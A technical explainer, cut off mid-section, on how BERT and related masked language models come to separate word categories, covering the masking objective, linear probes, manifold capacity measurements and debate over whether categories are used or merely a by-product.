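# How masked word prediction gives rise to word categories inside language models

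## How masked word prediction works, and what word categories are

A masked language model is a neural network that learns to fill gaps in text. A program hides some of the words in a passage, and the network uses the words on both sides of each gap to compute how probable each word in its vocabulary is there. Training then adjusts the network to give the original word a higher probability. The best-known model of this kind is BERT. Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, without grammatical labels.

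BERT's training text has no labels marking "dog" as a noun or "Paris" as a place. Yet when researchers look at the numbers BERT computes while making a prediction, they find that those for nouns are separate from those for verbs, and those for names of people are separate from those for names of places. Any explanation of this has to start with the details of the training.

### The training task

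A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens: whole words where the word is common, pieces of words where it is rare. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 of them. Write $x$ for the original sequence, $M$ for the positions the network has to predict, and $\tilde{x}$ for the sequence after the program has altered those positions. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

$$L = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

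averaged over a great many texts and random choices of $M$. Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, write the same quantity without the minus sign, as something to maximise. With natural logarithms, a hidden word that got probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and one that got 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident misses are expensive. Positions outside $M$ add nothing.

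Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the token positions at random. They replaced the token with [MASK] at 80% of these positions, replaced it with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. If the last word of "my dog is hairy" is picked, the network usually gets "my dog is [MASK]", but it sometimes gets the original sentence or one with a random word, such as "my dog is apple". The target is "hairy" in all three cases. A full-length input of 512 tokens has about 77 targets, about 61 of them masked.

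[MASK] never appears in ordinary text, so a network trained to predict only at masks would face a mismatch when people used it on real sentences. The 20% of targets that aren't masked are meant to reduce this mismatch. Since any visible word may be a target or a random replacement, the network also has to keep a usable representation at every position. Visible words therefore get some direct training, though at far fewer positions than masks.

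It is less clear how much this mixture helps, and the exact percentages used in BERT seem to be more a convention than a requirement. When Devlin and colleagues froze BERT and trained a separate classifier to find names in text, the mixture scored 94.9 and masks alone scored 94.0. When they retrained the whole network to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the mixture scored 84.2 and masks alone 84.3. Wettig and colleagues later found that masks alone usually did better than the mixture. They also found that the best masking rate was 40% for their large models and 20% for their base-sized ones, rather than 15%. A large model trained with 80% of its text masked still kept about 95% of its performance on later tasks.

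Current masked models are trained on the same task with different settings. ModernBERT is the usual reference point. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024), in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, trained it on 2 trillion tokens with 30% masking and dropped BERT's second task, deciding whether two passages were neighbours. EuroBERT, mmBERT and Ettin belong to the same family. A newer member, from September 2026, takes images as well as text. Lac and Wu (2026), in *NeoMME*, trained it with masked diffusion, in which the share of hidden text varies. Chatbots, which get nearly all the public attention, are mostly next-word models, which predict each word from the words before it. Masked models are used for search and classification. In late 2024, by Warner and colleagues' count, search models of the BERT type made up over half of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository.

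### One gap, from bottom to top

Take "Marie Curie cut the ribbon in Paris" and put [MASK] in place of "cut". BERT-base has twelve layers, which are successive processing steps, and each layer holds a list of 768 numbers for every position in the text. That list is the position's representation at that layer. (ModernBERT's base version has 22 layers, with the same 768 numbers.)

Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2019), in *SenseBERT*, give a clean account of where the list begins and ends. They write $W$ for a table with one column of numbers per vocabulary entry. If $x^{(j)}$ picks out the column for the token at position $j$, and $p^{(j)}$ is a vector for the position itself, the representation starts as

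$$v^{(j)}_{\text{input}} = W x^{(j)} + p^{(j)}$$

BERT also adds a vector that indicates which of two passages the token is in. Every masked position gets the same column of $W$, the one for [MASK]. The starting vector at the third position of the Curie sentence therefore encodes that it is third, but nothing about cutting, ribbons or verbs.

Context comes in through attention, the operation at the heart of each layer:

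$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Three learned matrices turn each position's current representation into a query, a key and a value, which are the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$; $d$ is the length of a key. For the masked position, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every position's key, scales the products, and turns them into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values. BERT-base runs twelve of these operations in parallel in each layer, adds their combined result to the existing representation, and passes the sum through a small network that processes each position separately.

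If the weight is high on "the", just to the right of the gap, the gap's representation can take in information that makes a verb more likely. "Curie", on the left, may help too. By the second layer, the representations of those neighbours also contain context, so the gap can draw on combinations of words. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) likewise describe a representation that starts out independent of context and is updated at each layer with information from other positions.

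After the last layer the table $W$ works in reverse. The score of a word $w$ is the product of its column with the final representation, and a softmax turns all the scores into probabilities:

$$y_w = W_w^\top v_{\text{output}}, \qquad p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(y_w)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(y_{w'})}$$

A forum thread, *Understanding BertLMPredictionHead*, quotes the working code, which also transforms the vector once more before scoring and adds a fixed bias for each token. If we ignore the biases, the scores of two words $w$ and $w'$ differ by $(W_w - W_{w'})^\top v_{\text{output}}$, so words with similar columns get similar scores in any gap.

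Levine and colleagues give the example "This ___ is delicious", where the missing word may be "bass", "chocolate" or "pickle". The input is the same in all three cases, so no network can be sure which word is missing. If the word is "chocolate" half the time, "pickle" 30% of the time and "bass" 20%, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The best prediction is therefore spread over things people eat. Any other gap that the same words fill in the same proportions needs nearly the same scores, and so most likely a similar representation at the top of the network.

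That is a good part of an argument for why gaps might group by category without labels, but it covers only the top layer and describes an ideal predictor. Levine and colleagues found that BERT often gets broad word senses wrong, and built a version that also trains on senses from WordNet, a lexical database.

### Parts of speech, named entities and semantic tags

Parts of speech are the oldest of the three labelling systems in this research. *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces a list of eight, including noun, verb and pronoun, to a Greek grammar of about 100 BC. Work on English mostly uses the 36 finer tags of the Penn Treebank, a large collection of hand-labelled text.

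Named-entity types sort names into categories such as people, organisations and places. A name can span several words, so each type has one label for the first word of a name (B) and another for the words that continue it (I). Words outside names get the label O, so $n$ types give $2n+1$ labels.

Semantic tags, the least familiar kind, label what a word contributes to the meaning of a sentence, which parts of speech often don't capture. The Penn tags, for instance, class both "no" and "every" as determiners, although "no man" and "every man" mean different things. *Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze and Bos, 2017) presents a set of 73 semantic tags that puts "no" under negation and "every" under universal quantifiers.

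Here is the Curie sentence under all three systems.

| Word | Part of speech | Named entity | Semantic tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie | NNP (proper noun) | B-PER (begins a person's name) | PER (person), one tag for the full name |
| Curie | NNP | I-PER (continues it) | as above |
| cut | VBD (past-tense verb) | O | EPS (event, past simple) |
| the | DT (determiner) | O | DEF (definite) |
| ribbon | NN (singular noun) | O | CON (concept) |
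| in | IN (preposition) | O | REL (relation) |
| Paris | NNP | B-GPE (begins a place with a government) | GPE (the same) |

These labels apply to words in context, not to dictionary entries. "Cut" is a past-tense verb here, a base-form verb in "she will cut it" and a noun in "the cut healed". A word's label can also change in one system but stay the same in another. Abzianidze and Bos give the example of "green", which is an adjective in "The plants are dark green" and a noun in "The plants are a dark green", but its semantic tag is colour in both.

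Still, a tagger can predict most labels from the word alone. Abzianidze and Bos tested one that ignores context and always picks a word's most frequent semantic tag, and it was right 82% of the time. For English parts of speech, the same method is right about 92% of the time.

### Linear separability and probes

If a representation had two numbers instead of 768, each word in context would be a point on a plane. Two nouns might lie at (1, 1) and (2, 1), and two verbs at (3, 3) and (4, 2). The line $x + y = 4$ has the nouns on one side and the verbs on the other, so the two groups are linearly separable. With 768 numbers, the line becomes a hyperplane, a flat boundary with an equation of the form $w \cdot h + b = 0$, where $h$ is the representation.

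If the nouns are at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the verbs are at (0, 1) and (1, 0), the corners of a square, no straight line separates the nouns from the verbs. If $w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2 + b$ were negative for both nouns and positive for both verbs, adding the two noun cases would give $w_1 + w_2 + 2b < 0$, but adding the two verb cases would give $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$, which is a contradiction. A line can still separate any single corner from the other three, so each word can be separable from the rest even when the categories are not separable from each other.

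High dimensions mostly remove this problem but introduce another. A hyperplane in 768 dimensions can separate 769 points in general position under any two-way labeling. So if a sample has only a few dozen words, and the instances of each word sit close together, a hyperplane can separate almost any two groups of them, whether nouns from verbs or one random half from the other. A clean split between nouns and verbs is therefore weak evidence of word categories on its own. Researchers need large samples and comparisons with arbitrary groupings, or a measure such as manifold capacity, which is how many clouds of points per dimension a hyperplane can still separate.

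Researchers commonly test what a layer represents with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from that layer's representations while the network stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers placed at many points along the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, their probes' error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the last layer. They note that the loss acts directly on only the last layer, so any separation of classes in earlier layers is a by-product. Their probes predicted the same classes the network was trained to predict, whereas BERT is trained to predict words, so the separation of word categories is a by-product even in its last layer.

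A probe also can't show whether a network uses the property it detects. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes $f_l(x)$ for the representation at layer $l$ and $g$ for the probe that maps it to a property $z$. If $g$ does well, $z$ is readable at that layer. But training $g$ doesn't involve the predictions of the network $f$, so the result doesn't show whether $f$ uses $z$ to make them. Belinkov cites an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on data where a property was the same in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could sometimes still read the property from the representations.

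### A masked position or a visible word

Researchers can probe a masked position to study how category information arrives, or a visible word to study what the layers do with information that was there from the start. At a masked position, the label is that of the hidden word. All masked positions start from the same [MASK] vector, so if the vectors for hidden verbs and nouns differ in later layers, the difference must have come from context (or, to a small extent, from the position in the text). A visible word such as "cut" starts from its own column of $W$, so a probe can get most labels right at the bottom layer by recognising the word, and context is needed only for the ambiguous cases.

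Some gaps are also easier to fill than others. In "[MASK] Kong", an example from Wettig and colleagues, the single neighbouring word makes "Hong" almost certain, and knowing the word is enough to know its category. In "Marie Curie [MASK] the ribbon", a past-tense verb is likely, but it could be "cut", "tied", "held" or "saw". If working out the category ever helps to find the word, it should help in gaps like this one.

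*Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou et al., 2020) suggests that BERT perhaps does use category information in this way. A simpler explanation is that the loss rewards the network for telling words apart, and categories may separate only because the words in them do. That leaves two questions, and answering one may not answer the other: why categories separate without anyone labeling them, and whether the model uses them to predict the hidden word.

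## Measuring category separation at masked positions in BERT

An experiment by Jonathan Mamou and colleagues suggests that BERT uses categories to find a masked word. In *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations*, they masked words in labelled text and measured, at every layer, how easily hyperplanes could separate the representations of masked positions by the category of the hidden word. A "manifold" here is a cloud of points made up of the sampled representations of one word or one category.

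Mamou and colleagues measured separation with manifold capacity rather than probe accuracy. A probe tests one division, such as verbs against everything else, while capacity measures how easily the clouds can be separated when they are sorted into two groups at random. A theory relates capacity to the clouds' size and shape. Physicists developed this theory to study how brains recognise objects, and researchers had applied it to image and speech networks before Mamou and colleagues applied it to language models.

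### How many clouds a hyperplane can separate

In a layer that holds $N$ numbers for each position, a researcher collects $P$ clouds of representations, say one per part of speech. The researcher randomly labels each cloud +1 or −1 with equal probability, giving every point in a cloud the same label. The researcher then looks for a vector $w$ such that $w \cdot h$ is positive for every point $h$ labeled +1 and negative for every point labeled −1. (The theory considers only hyperplanes through the origin, so the constant $b$ is zero.) The researcher repeats this many times with new random labels.

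When $N$ is large, the share of labellings that work drops suddenly from nearly all to nearly none as $P$ grows. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) defines the capacity $\alpha$ as the ratio $P/N$ at which this drop happens.

The highest possible capacity with random labels is 2, and clouds reach it when each has shrunk to a single point. An old counting formula shows why. For $P$ points in general position, the number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce is

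$$C(P,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}$$

out of $2^P$. Four points in a plane give $2(1+3) = 8$ out of 16, or exactly half. The share is always exactly half when $P = 2N$, because the sum then covers half of a symmetrical row of binomial coefficients. Only the abruptness of the drop depends on $N$. In BERT-base, with 768 dimensions, the halfway mark is 1,536 points. With 1,400 points, more than 99.9% of labellings work, and with 1,700 points fewer than 0.01% do.

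Larger clouds are harder to separate, since the hyperplane has to keep every point of a cloud on the same side. The worst case for a sample of $M$ points per cloud is one in which the points of a cloud have nothing in common. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, point out that $P$ such clouds are as hard to separate as $M \cdot P$ unrelated points. The separation works as long as $M \cdot P < 2N$, so the floor is

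$$\alpha_{\text{floor}} = \frac{2}{M}$$

Mamou and colleagues took 50 samples per cloud, which makes the lower bound on capacity $2/50 = 0.04$ clouds per dimension. In 768 dimensions, that is about 31 clouds, compared with 1,536 if each cloud had shrunk to a point.

With samples of this size, a hyperplane is also unlikely to separate the clouds by chance. The experiment had 33 parts of speech, so 1,650 points. If the points within each cloud had nothing in common, fewer than 1% of random labellings would be separable by a hyperplane.

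A researcher with a fixed set of clouds can find the limit of separation by removing dimensions instead of adding clouds. Cohen and colleagues projected representations at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions until the clouds could be separated for only half of the random labellings. For example, if 80 clouds reach that point at 400 dimensions, their capacity is $80/400 = 0.2$. The theory also gives an estimate directly from the samples, without this search, and Cohen and colleagues found that the two methods agreed well on image networks.

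### Radius, dimension and correlated centres

Close to capacity, a separating hyperplane can move very little, and a few anchor points determine its possible positions. Each cloud contributes at most one anchor point, which may be one of the cloud's own points or lie between them. The anchor point generally changes when the clouds are randomly relabelled, so many labellings give each cloud a distribution of anchor points.

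Chung and colleagues derive two measures from this distribution. Write $\tilde{s}$ for an anchor point's displacement from the centre of its cloud, $\hat{s}$ for the direction of that displacement, and $t$ for a random vector that stands in for the effect of all the other clouds. The radius $R$ and dimension $D$ are then

$$R^2 = \langle \|\tilde{s}\|^2 \rangle, \qquad D = \langle (t \cdot \hat{s})^2 \rangle$$

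where the angle brackets denote averages. The radius is in units of the distance between the origin and the cloud's centre, so a cloud can get a smaller radius by moving outwards as well as by shrinking. The dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points spread. It can be far below the number of directions in which the cloud varies at all. For one class of photographs in an image classifier, Chung and colleagues counted 1,023 directions of variation, but the effective dimension was only about 15 once they scaled the cloud down to a small size.

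If $D$ is above about five, the capacity is close to that of round balls with the same radius and dimension:

$$\alpha \approx \alpha_0\!\left(\frac{R\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{1+R^2}}\right), \qquad \frac{1}{\alpha_0(\kappa)} = \int_{-\infty}^{\kappa} (\kappa - t)^2\, \frac{e^{-t^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, dt$$

Here $\alpha_0(\kappa)$ is the capacity for single points that have to stay at least a distance $\kappa$ from the hyperplane. In effect, the formula replaces each cloud with its centre and adds a safety margin for the cloud's extent. With no margin, the integral is 1/2 and the capacity is 2. With a large margin, the integral is close to $\kappa^2$, which leaves

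$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}$$

Clouds become easier to separate when their radius $R$ shrinks or they spread in fewer dimensions $D$. If the radius is small, only the product $R\sqrt{D}$ matters. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) describes this as a trade-off in which a cloud can double its radius without lowering the capacity if it spreads in a quarter as many dimensions.

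For clouds of $M$ random points, Cohen and colleagues derive $R = \sqrt{\pi - 1}$, about 1.46, and $D = \pi M / (2(\pi-1))$, which is about 36.7 for 50 points. With these values, the simpler formula gives a capacity of exactly $2/M$, or 0.04 for 50 points, which matches the floor. If a later layer reduced the radius to 1.2 and the dimension to 30, the smaller radius alone would raise the capacity to 0.046, the smaller dimension alone to 0.049, and both together to 0.056, an increase of about 40%.

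The formula assumes that the centres of the clouds lie in unrelated directions, but in real networks they are often correlated. Cohen and colleagues measure this correlation by averaging the absolute cosine of the angle between centres over all pairs of clouds. Correlated centres lower the capacity because random labels often put close neighbours on opposite sides. If the clouds for singular and plural nouns nearly coincide, half of all labellings require a hyperplane to pass between them. To apply the formula to correlated centres, Cohen and colleagues find the directions that the centres share, project the clouds onto the remaining directions, and compute $R$ and $D$ there.

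The capacity of word clouds is high when words are easy to tell apart, whatever their categories. If "dog", "cat" and "house" move closer together because all three are nouns, this capacity goes down, other things being equal, even though the grouping by category has improved. Capacity reflects that improvement only when a researcher builds one cloud per category.

Clouds also differ in capacity, and the capacity of the whole set is the harmonic mean of the individual capacities. If half the clouds have a capacity of 0.05 and half have 0.2, the overall capacity is 0.08, lower than the ordinary average of 0.125. A few easily separated categories therefore can't raise the overall capacity much.

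### From words to clouds

Mamou and colleagues applied this to five kinds of label. They made clouds for 80 frequent words, 33 part-of-speech tags, 61 semantic tags, and the named-entity tags of OntoNotes, a large collection of hand-labelled text. The fifth kind was dependency depth, the number of links between a word and the top of its sentence's dependency tree. In this tree, each word below the top attaches to the word it modifies or completes. In "Marie Curie cut the ribbon", "cut" is at the top, "ribbon" attaches to "cut", and "the" attaches to "ribbon", so their depths are 0, 1 and 2.

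Each cloud had 50 instances, and the sampling was repeated five times. To build the masked cloud for past-tense verbs, for example, one takes 50 sentences that contain such a verb, replaces the verb with [MASK], runs the sentences through the network, and records the representation at the masked position in every layer. The hidden verbs may all be different, whereas in the cloud for the word "said" the hidden word is always "said".

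The study covered BERT and three related models. RoBERTa has the same design but was trained for longer on more text, ALBERT reuses one set of weights in all its layers, and DistilBERT is a smaller copy of BERT with half as many layers. The study also included GPT, which predicts the next word and has no [MASK] symbol, so the comparison between masked positions and visible words makes sense only for the other four models.

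At BERT's masked positions, capacity rose with depth by similar proportions for words, parts of speech, named entities and semantic tags. All three geometric measures contributed to the rise. Representations of masked words from the same category moved closer together relative to the distance of their centre from the origin and varied in fewer directions, while the centres of different categories became less correlated. (The opening sentence on word clouds in the paper's supplement mistakenly reverses these trends, but the sentences after it agree with the main text.) At visible words, capacity fell with depth.

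The capacity for dependency depth fell at masked positions too, so the rise doesn't extend to every linguistic property. Unlike the other labels, depth gives little information about which word is missing. A noun or an adjective can be one link from the top of the tree or five. A gap's depth may help a network work out the sentence structure, but keeping gaps of equal depth together would do little to help a layer predict the missing word.

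Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019), in *exBERT*, illustrated these changes with a single masked word, "escape", in a sentence about a girl who ran to a pub "to escape the din of her city". At each layer, they compared the representation at the masked position with BERT's representations of the words in *The Wizard of Oz* and counted the parts of speech of the 50 most similar words. In an early layer, most matches were punctuation marks and determiners, and the masked position attended most strongly to itself. Some verbs appeared among the matches at layer 5, and by layer 6 the matches clearly indicated a verb. Prepositions also appeared in later layers, but the last layer indicated a verb.

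The network's top predictions for the masked word included "pass", "see", "hear" and "breathe", all of which can be verbs, but not the correct word, "escape". So the representation at a masked position can reflect the right category even when the network doesn't predict the right word, as one would expect if categories are easier to infer from context. But one sentence can't show how typical this is, and Hoover and colleagues compared a masked position with visible words, whose representations also differ for other reasons. Mamou and colleagues compared thousands of masked positions with each other.

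### An untrained network and shuffled labels

Mamou and colleagues ran two controls, and neither reproduced the rise. In the first, they repeated the measurement on an untrained network to test whether BERT's architecture could produce the rise without training. Even with random weights, attention mixes information from neighbouring words into the gap, and gaps that hide nouns tend to have different neighbours from gaps that hide verbs. In the second, they kept the trained network but shuffled the labels, assigning instances to clouds at random, to test whether any set of 50 gaps would become easier to separate in later layers.

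Cohen and colleagues had used the same two controls on AlexNet, an image classifier, where each cloud came from photographs of one kind of object. In the trained network, the dimension of the clouds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20, and the radius from above 1.4 to 0.8. By the simpler formula, this is roughly a sevenfold rise in capacity. The untrained network improved very little, and the shuffled clouds stayed the same from layer to layer. At the input, the real clouds hardly differed from the shuffled ones, and their radius was close to the 1.46 that the theory predicts for random points.

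The controls show that BERT's masked positions separate by category because of something the network learns in training. They do a good job of ruling out effects of the architecture and the sampling.

### The proposal that categories help to predict the word

Mamou and colleagues write that the separation arises "perhaps" because the network uses category information to predict the hidden word. They are right to hedge, since they measured the representations but not how later layers use them.

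The proposal has an obvious appeal. If every word had a single category $k(w)$, the probability of a word $w$ in a context $c$ would split into two factors:

$$p(w \mid c) = p(k(w) \mid c) \cdot p(w \mid k(w), c)$$

In "Marie Curie [MASK] the ribbon", the network might give past-tense verbs a total probability of 0.9 and "cut" a probability of 0.3 among those verbs, so the probability of "cut" is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. Identifying the category first would rule out most of the vocabulary, and the remaining layers could then compute which past-tense verbs fit "ribbon".

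But the equation holds for any way of sorting the vocabulary, including by first letter. The probability of "cut" is also the probability that the word begins with "c" times the probability of "cut" among words that begin with "c", and this doesn't show that BERT computes the first letter before predicting the word. Part of speech is a more plausible intermediate step because a few neighbouring words often narrow it down, while they usually reveal little about the first letter. Still, a network can reach the correct probabilities without that step.

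The proposal is that category information is present at the masked position before the network has selected a word, and that later layers rely on this information, so the prediction would be worse without it. Capacity is evidence about the first claim but not the second.

### How separation could be a by-product

The rival explanation starts from the last step of the network, where the score of each word is the product of its column in the table $W$ with the final representation $v$. If we leave out the biases, the log-probability of the hidden word $x$ is

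$$\log p(x) = W_x^\top v - \log \sum_w \exp(W_w^\top v)$$

and its derivative with respect to $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial v} = W_x - \sum_w p(w)\, W_w$$

Moving $v$ in this direction raises the probability of the hidden word fastest. The direction points towards the column of the correct word and away from the average column of the words the network currently predicts. Training can adjust only the network's weights, not $v$ directly, and the signal that reaches them through the gap is this derivative, which contains no term for categories.

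Whether categories separate anyway depends on the columns. Take a vocabulary of four words and two ways of arranging their columns in a plane.

| Word | Arrangement A | Arrangement B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| cat | (3, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| ran | (−3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| sat | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |

If all four words start with equal probability, the average column is (0, 0) in both arrangements, and each gap is pushed straight towards the column of the word it hides. In arrangement A, the gaps that hide "dog" and "cat" move right and those that hide "ran" and "sat" move left, so a vertical line separates the nouns from the verbs. In arrangement B, the gaps that hide nouns end up at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from the gaps that hide verbs. The only difference is that words of the same class have similar columns in arrangement A, which separates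 the classes without any part of the network having to compute "noun" and then use it.

Arrangement A also has an advantage in training. At a gap where "dog" and "cat" are equally likely and neither verb fits, the representation (1, 0) in arrangement A gives both nouns a score of 3 and both verbs a score of −3. Arrangement B can't do this because its columns for "dog" and "cat" are exact opposites. Their scores can be equal only if both are zero, and then at least one of the verbs scores as high or higher. Real text is full of gaps that fit many nouns but no verbs, so training favors similar columns for nouns. This pressure would disappear if every word had its own dimension, but BERT-base has only 768 dimensions for about 30,000 tokens.

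There is evidence that word vectors do cluster in this way. *Unsupervised POS Induction with Word Embeddings* (2015), which used much simpler models that learn one fixed vector per word, reports that the words closest to the centre of each induced class generally belonged to the right part of speech. The five words nearest to the centre of the English verbs were "entails", "aspires", "attaches", "foresees" and "deems". These words are almost always verbs, though not typical ones.

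More recently, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) measured the distances between the vectors of every pair of words in two large next-word models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*. They correlated these distances with a grammatical distance, which is 0 if two words share a part of speech and 1 if they don't. The correlation rose early in training, peaked around 15% of the way through, then levelled off. The correlations were low in absolute terms, as expected, because a word's vector reflects many things besides part of speech. They also tested random groups of words to see how much correlation arises without any grammatical information.

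They found much the same structure in the input and output vectors, and the by-product explanation depends on its presence in the output vectors. The main weakness of this evidence is that Pythia and OLMo are not masked language models. Unlike BERT, they also keep separate tables for input and output. It would be surprising if BERT's columns had no grammatical structure, but that structure could well be stronger or weaker than in these two models.

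Deep Speech 2, a network that turns recorded speech into letters, offers a parallel to BERT's masked results. In *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition*, Stephenson, Feather and colleagues measured the capacity of several kinds of cloud in this network. Words and parts of speech both became more separable in later layers, although the training labels mark neither. The network isn't trained to fill in hidden words, so category separation doesn't depend on that task. But parts of speech may help with transcription, for instance when two words sound alike, so the result doesn't establish that the separation is a by-product.

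### Why the controls leave both explanations standing

Shuffling the labels in Mamou and colleagues' experiment moved individual gaps from cloud to cloud. Suppose that "of" accounts for ten of the 50 gaps in the cloud for prepositions. After shuffling, those ten gaps are scattered among the 33 clouds, and so are the gaps of every other word. The gaps in a shuffled cloud then share neither a category nor words, so comparing the shuffled clouds with the real ones can't show whether shared categories or shared words matter.

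This matters because some part-of-speech clouds consist almost entirely of one or a few words. The Penn Treebank has a tag just for "to" and another for the "there" of "there is". There are few determiners, and "the" and "a" are far more common than the rest. If words separate, these categories must separate too. But 50 instances of nouns or verbs may contain close to 50 different words, and averaging inverses gives such hard-to-separate clouds a large weight. Word separation isn't enough to explain why nouns and verbs separate, so the by-product explanation also requires words in the same category to have similar output vectors.

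A better control would keep words whole. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised one for probes. They gave each word the same random tag wherever it occurred, so "dog" and "ran" might always be tag 7 and "cat" always tag 12. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the words. On representations from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT, a linear probe predicted real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random tags with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so nearly all of its success could have come from memorising words.

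Hewitt and Liang's control could also be applied to clouds at masked positions by building invented categories out of whole words, with as many words in each as the real categories have, and measuring their capacity layer by layer. If the invented categories gained as much as the real ones, the separation of words would be enough to explain the whole rise, though that seems unlikely for nouns and verbs. If the real categories gained more, that would mean masked positions for different words of the same class lie close together. Both explanations predict this, however, since similar output vectors would have that effect whether or not the network ever used the category. The control could therefore rule out the crudest version of the by-product explanation, in which any collection of separate words would gain as much, but not the version with similar output vectors.

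Dividing each curve by its value at the first layer, as Mamou and colleagues do, also hides the absolute capacities. At that layer, context has barely begun to make masked positions differ, so a hyperplane has almost nothing to separate them by, and capacity should be close to the floor of 0.04 for words and categories alike. Capacity will then rise for any label that correlates with the hidden word's identity as the layers approach a prediction. The similar proportional rises for words, parts of speech, entities and semantic tags fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the proposal that categories help the model find the word.

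Dividing by the first layer also makes it hard to compare levels, because a small difference in the starting values changes the height of the whole curve. Stephenson and colleagues divided by the theoretical floor instead, which let them compare different kinds of cloud. In the final layers of their speech network, words were far more separable than phonemes (speech sounds). One could use the same scale to test whether BERT's masked positions end up better separated by word or by category.

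If BERT first determined the category and then used it to choose the word, capacity should rise in earlier layers for categories than for words. Hoover and colleagues' example fits this pattern, with a verb at layer 6 and specific verbs at the end, but they read off specific words only at the end. Even if capacity clearly rose first for categories, that wouldn't establish that BERT uses the category to choose the word. Context often determines the part of speech before it determines the word, so a representation that moved gradually towards the right word's column would pass through the region of the right class on its way.

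Both explanations thus predict nearly everything that Mamou and colleagues observed, but they differ on what should happen when the category is removed from a middle layer, a kind of test that *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced for BERT. If the later layers rely on the category, removing it should make the predictions worse. If the category is only a by-product, removing it should not, provided that the information about individual words stays in place. That condition is hard to meet when words of the same class have similar vectors, because the direction that distinguishes nouns from verbs then also helps distinguish "dog" from "ran".

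## Visible words: separation falls while tagging accuracy rises

A visible word enters BERT with its own vector, which is usually enough to identify its category. "The", for example, is a determiner almost wherever it occurs. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* measured manifold capacity (the number of vector clouds per dimension that a hyperplane can still separate) for both visible words and masked positions. For visible words, capacity was highest at the bottom of the network and fell with depth, the opposite of the trend at masked positions. It fell steeply when each cloud represented a single word and more mildly when each represented a category. The fall for semantic tags was about a tenth as large as for words, and capacity for named entities hardly changed.

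This is puzzling because researchers had found that the tagging accuracy of probes trained on BERT's layers rises from the bottom of the network to the middle. If nouns and verbs become harder to separate, a linear probe should get worse at telling them apart.

### Tagging accuracy by layer

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) trained linear probes for seventeen tasks on every layer of several frozen networks. These are some of their scores for BERT-base, out of 100. Layer 0 is the word vector before the network adds any context.

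| Layer | Part of speech | Semantic tag | Named entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 82.3 | 53.5 |
| 1 | 93.8 | 88.9 | 66.9 |
| 3 | 96.1 | 92.9 | 73.8 |
| 6 | 97.0 | 93.7 | 80.8 |
| 9 | 96.7 | 93.2 | 82.7 |
| 12 | 96.1 | 92.3 | 80.6 |

For parts of speech, more than half of the total gain comes in the first layer. Named entities gain far more from context and peak later, which makes sense because names are often ambiguous. "Washington" can be a person, a city or a government.

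All three scores dip again towards the top layers. The dip is small in BERT-base but large in the 24-layer BERT-large, where the part-of-speech score falls from 96.7 at layer 14 to 92.6 at layer 24, no better than at layer 1. So tagging accuracy rises with depth only through roughly the first half of the network.

Liu and colleagues suggest that, because a layer's vectors have a fixed size, storing more information specific to the training task leaves less room for general information. They tested this on versions of ELMo by retraining the word-prediction classifier on each layer. The layers that predicted words best did worse on the probing tasks. They conclude that networks learn such general features "incidentally", which is close to the view that categories are a by-product. But ELMo predicts the next and the previous word rather than a masked one, so the result may not hold for BERT.

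### Mixing weights and the expected layer

A probe on one layer can miss information that is spread over several. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, therefore gave their probes a weighted mix of layers. If $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the representation of word $i$ at layer $\ell$, the probe receives

$$h_i = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s^{(\ell)} h_i^{(\ell)}$$

The weights $s^{(\ell)}$ are positive and add up to one, and $\gamma$ scales the weighted sum. Training fits the weights and $\gamma$ along with the probe's parameters, separately for each task. The task's centre of gravity is the average layer under these weights, $\sum_\ell \ell\, s^{(\ell)}$.

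Their second measure uses a series of probes. The first sees only layer 0, the next sees layers 0 and 1, and so on. Write $\Delta^{(\ell)}$ for the improvement in score when the probe gains access to layer $\ell$. The expected layer is

$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell\, \Delta^{(\ell)}}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta^{(\ell)}}$$

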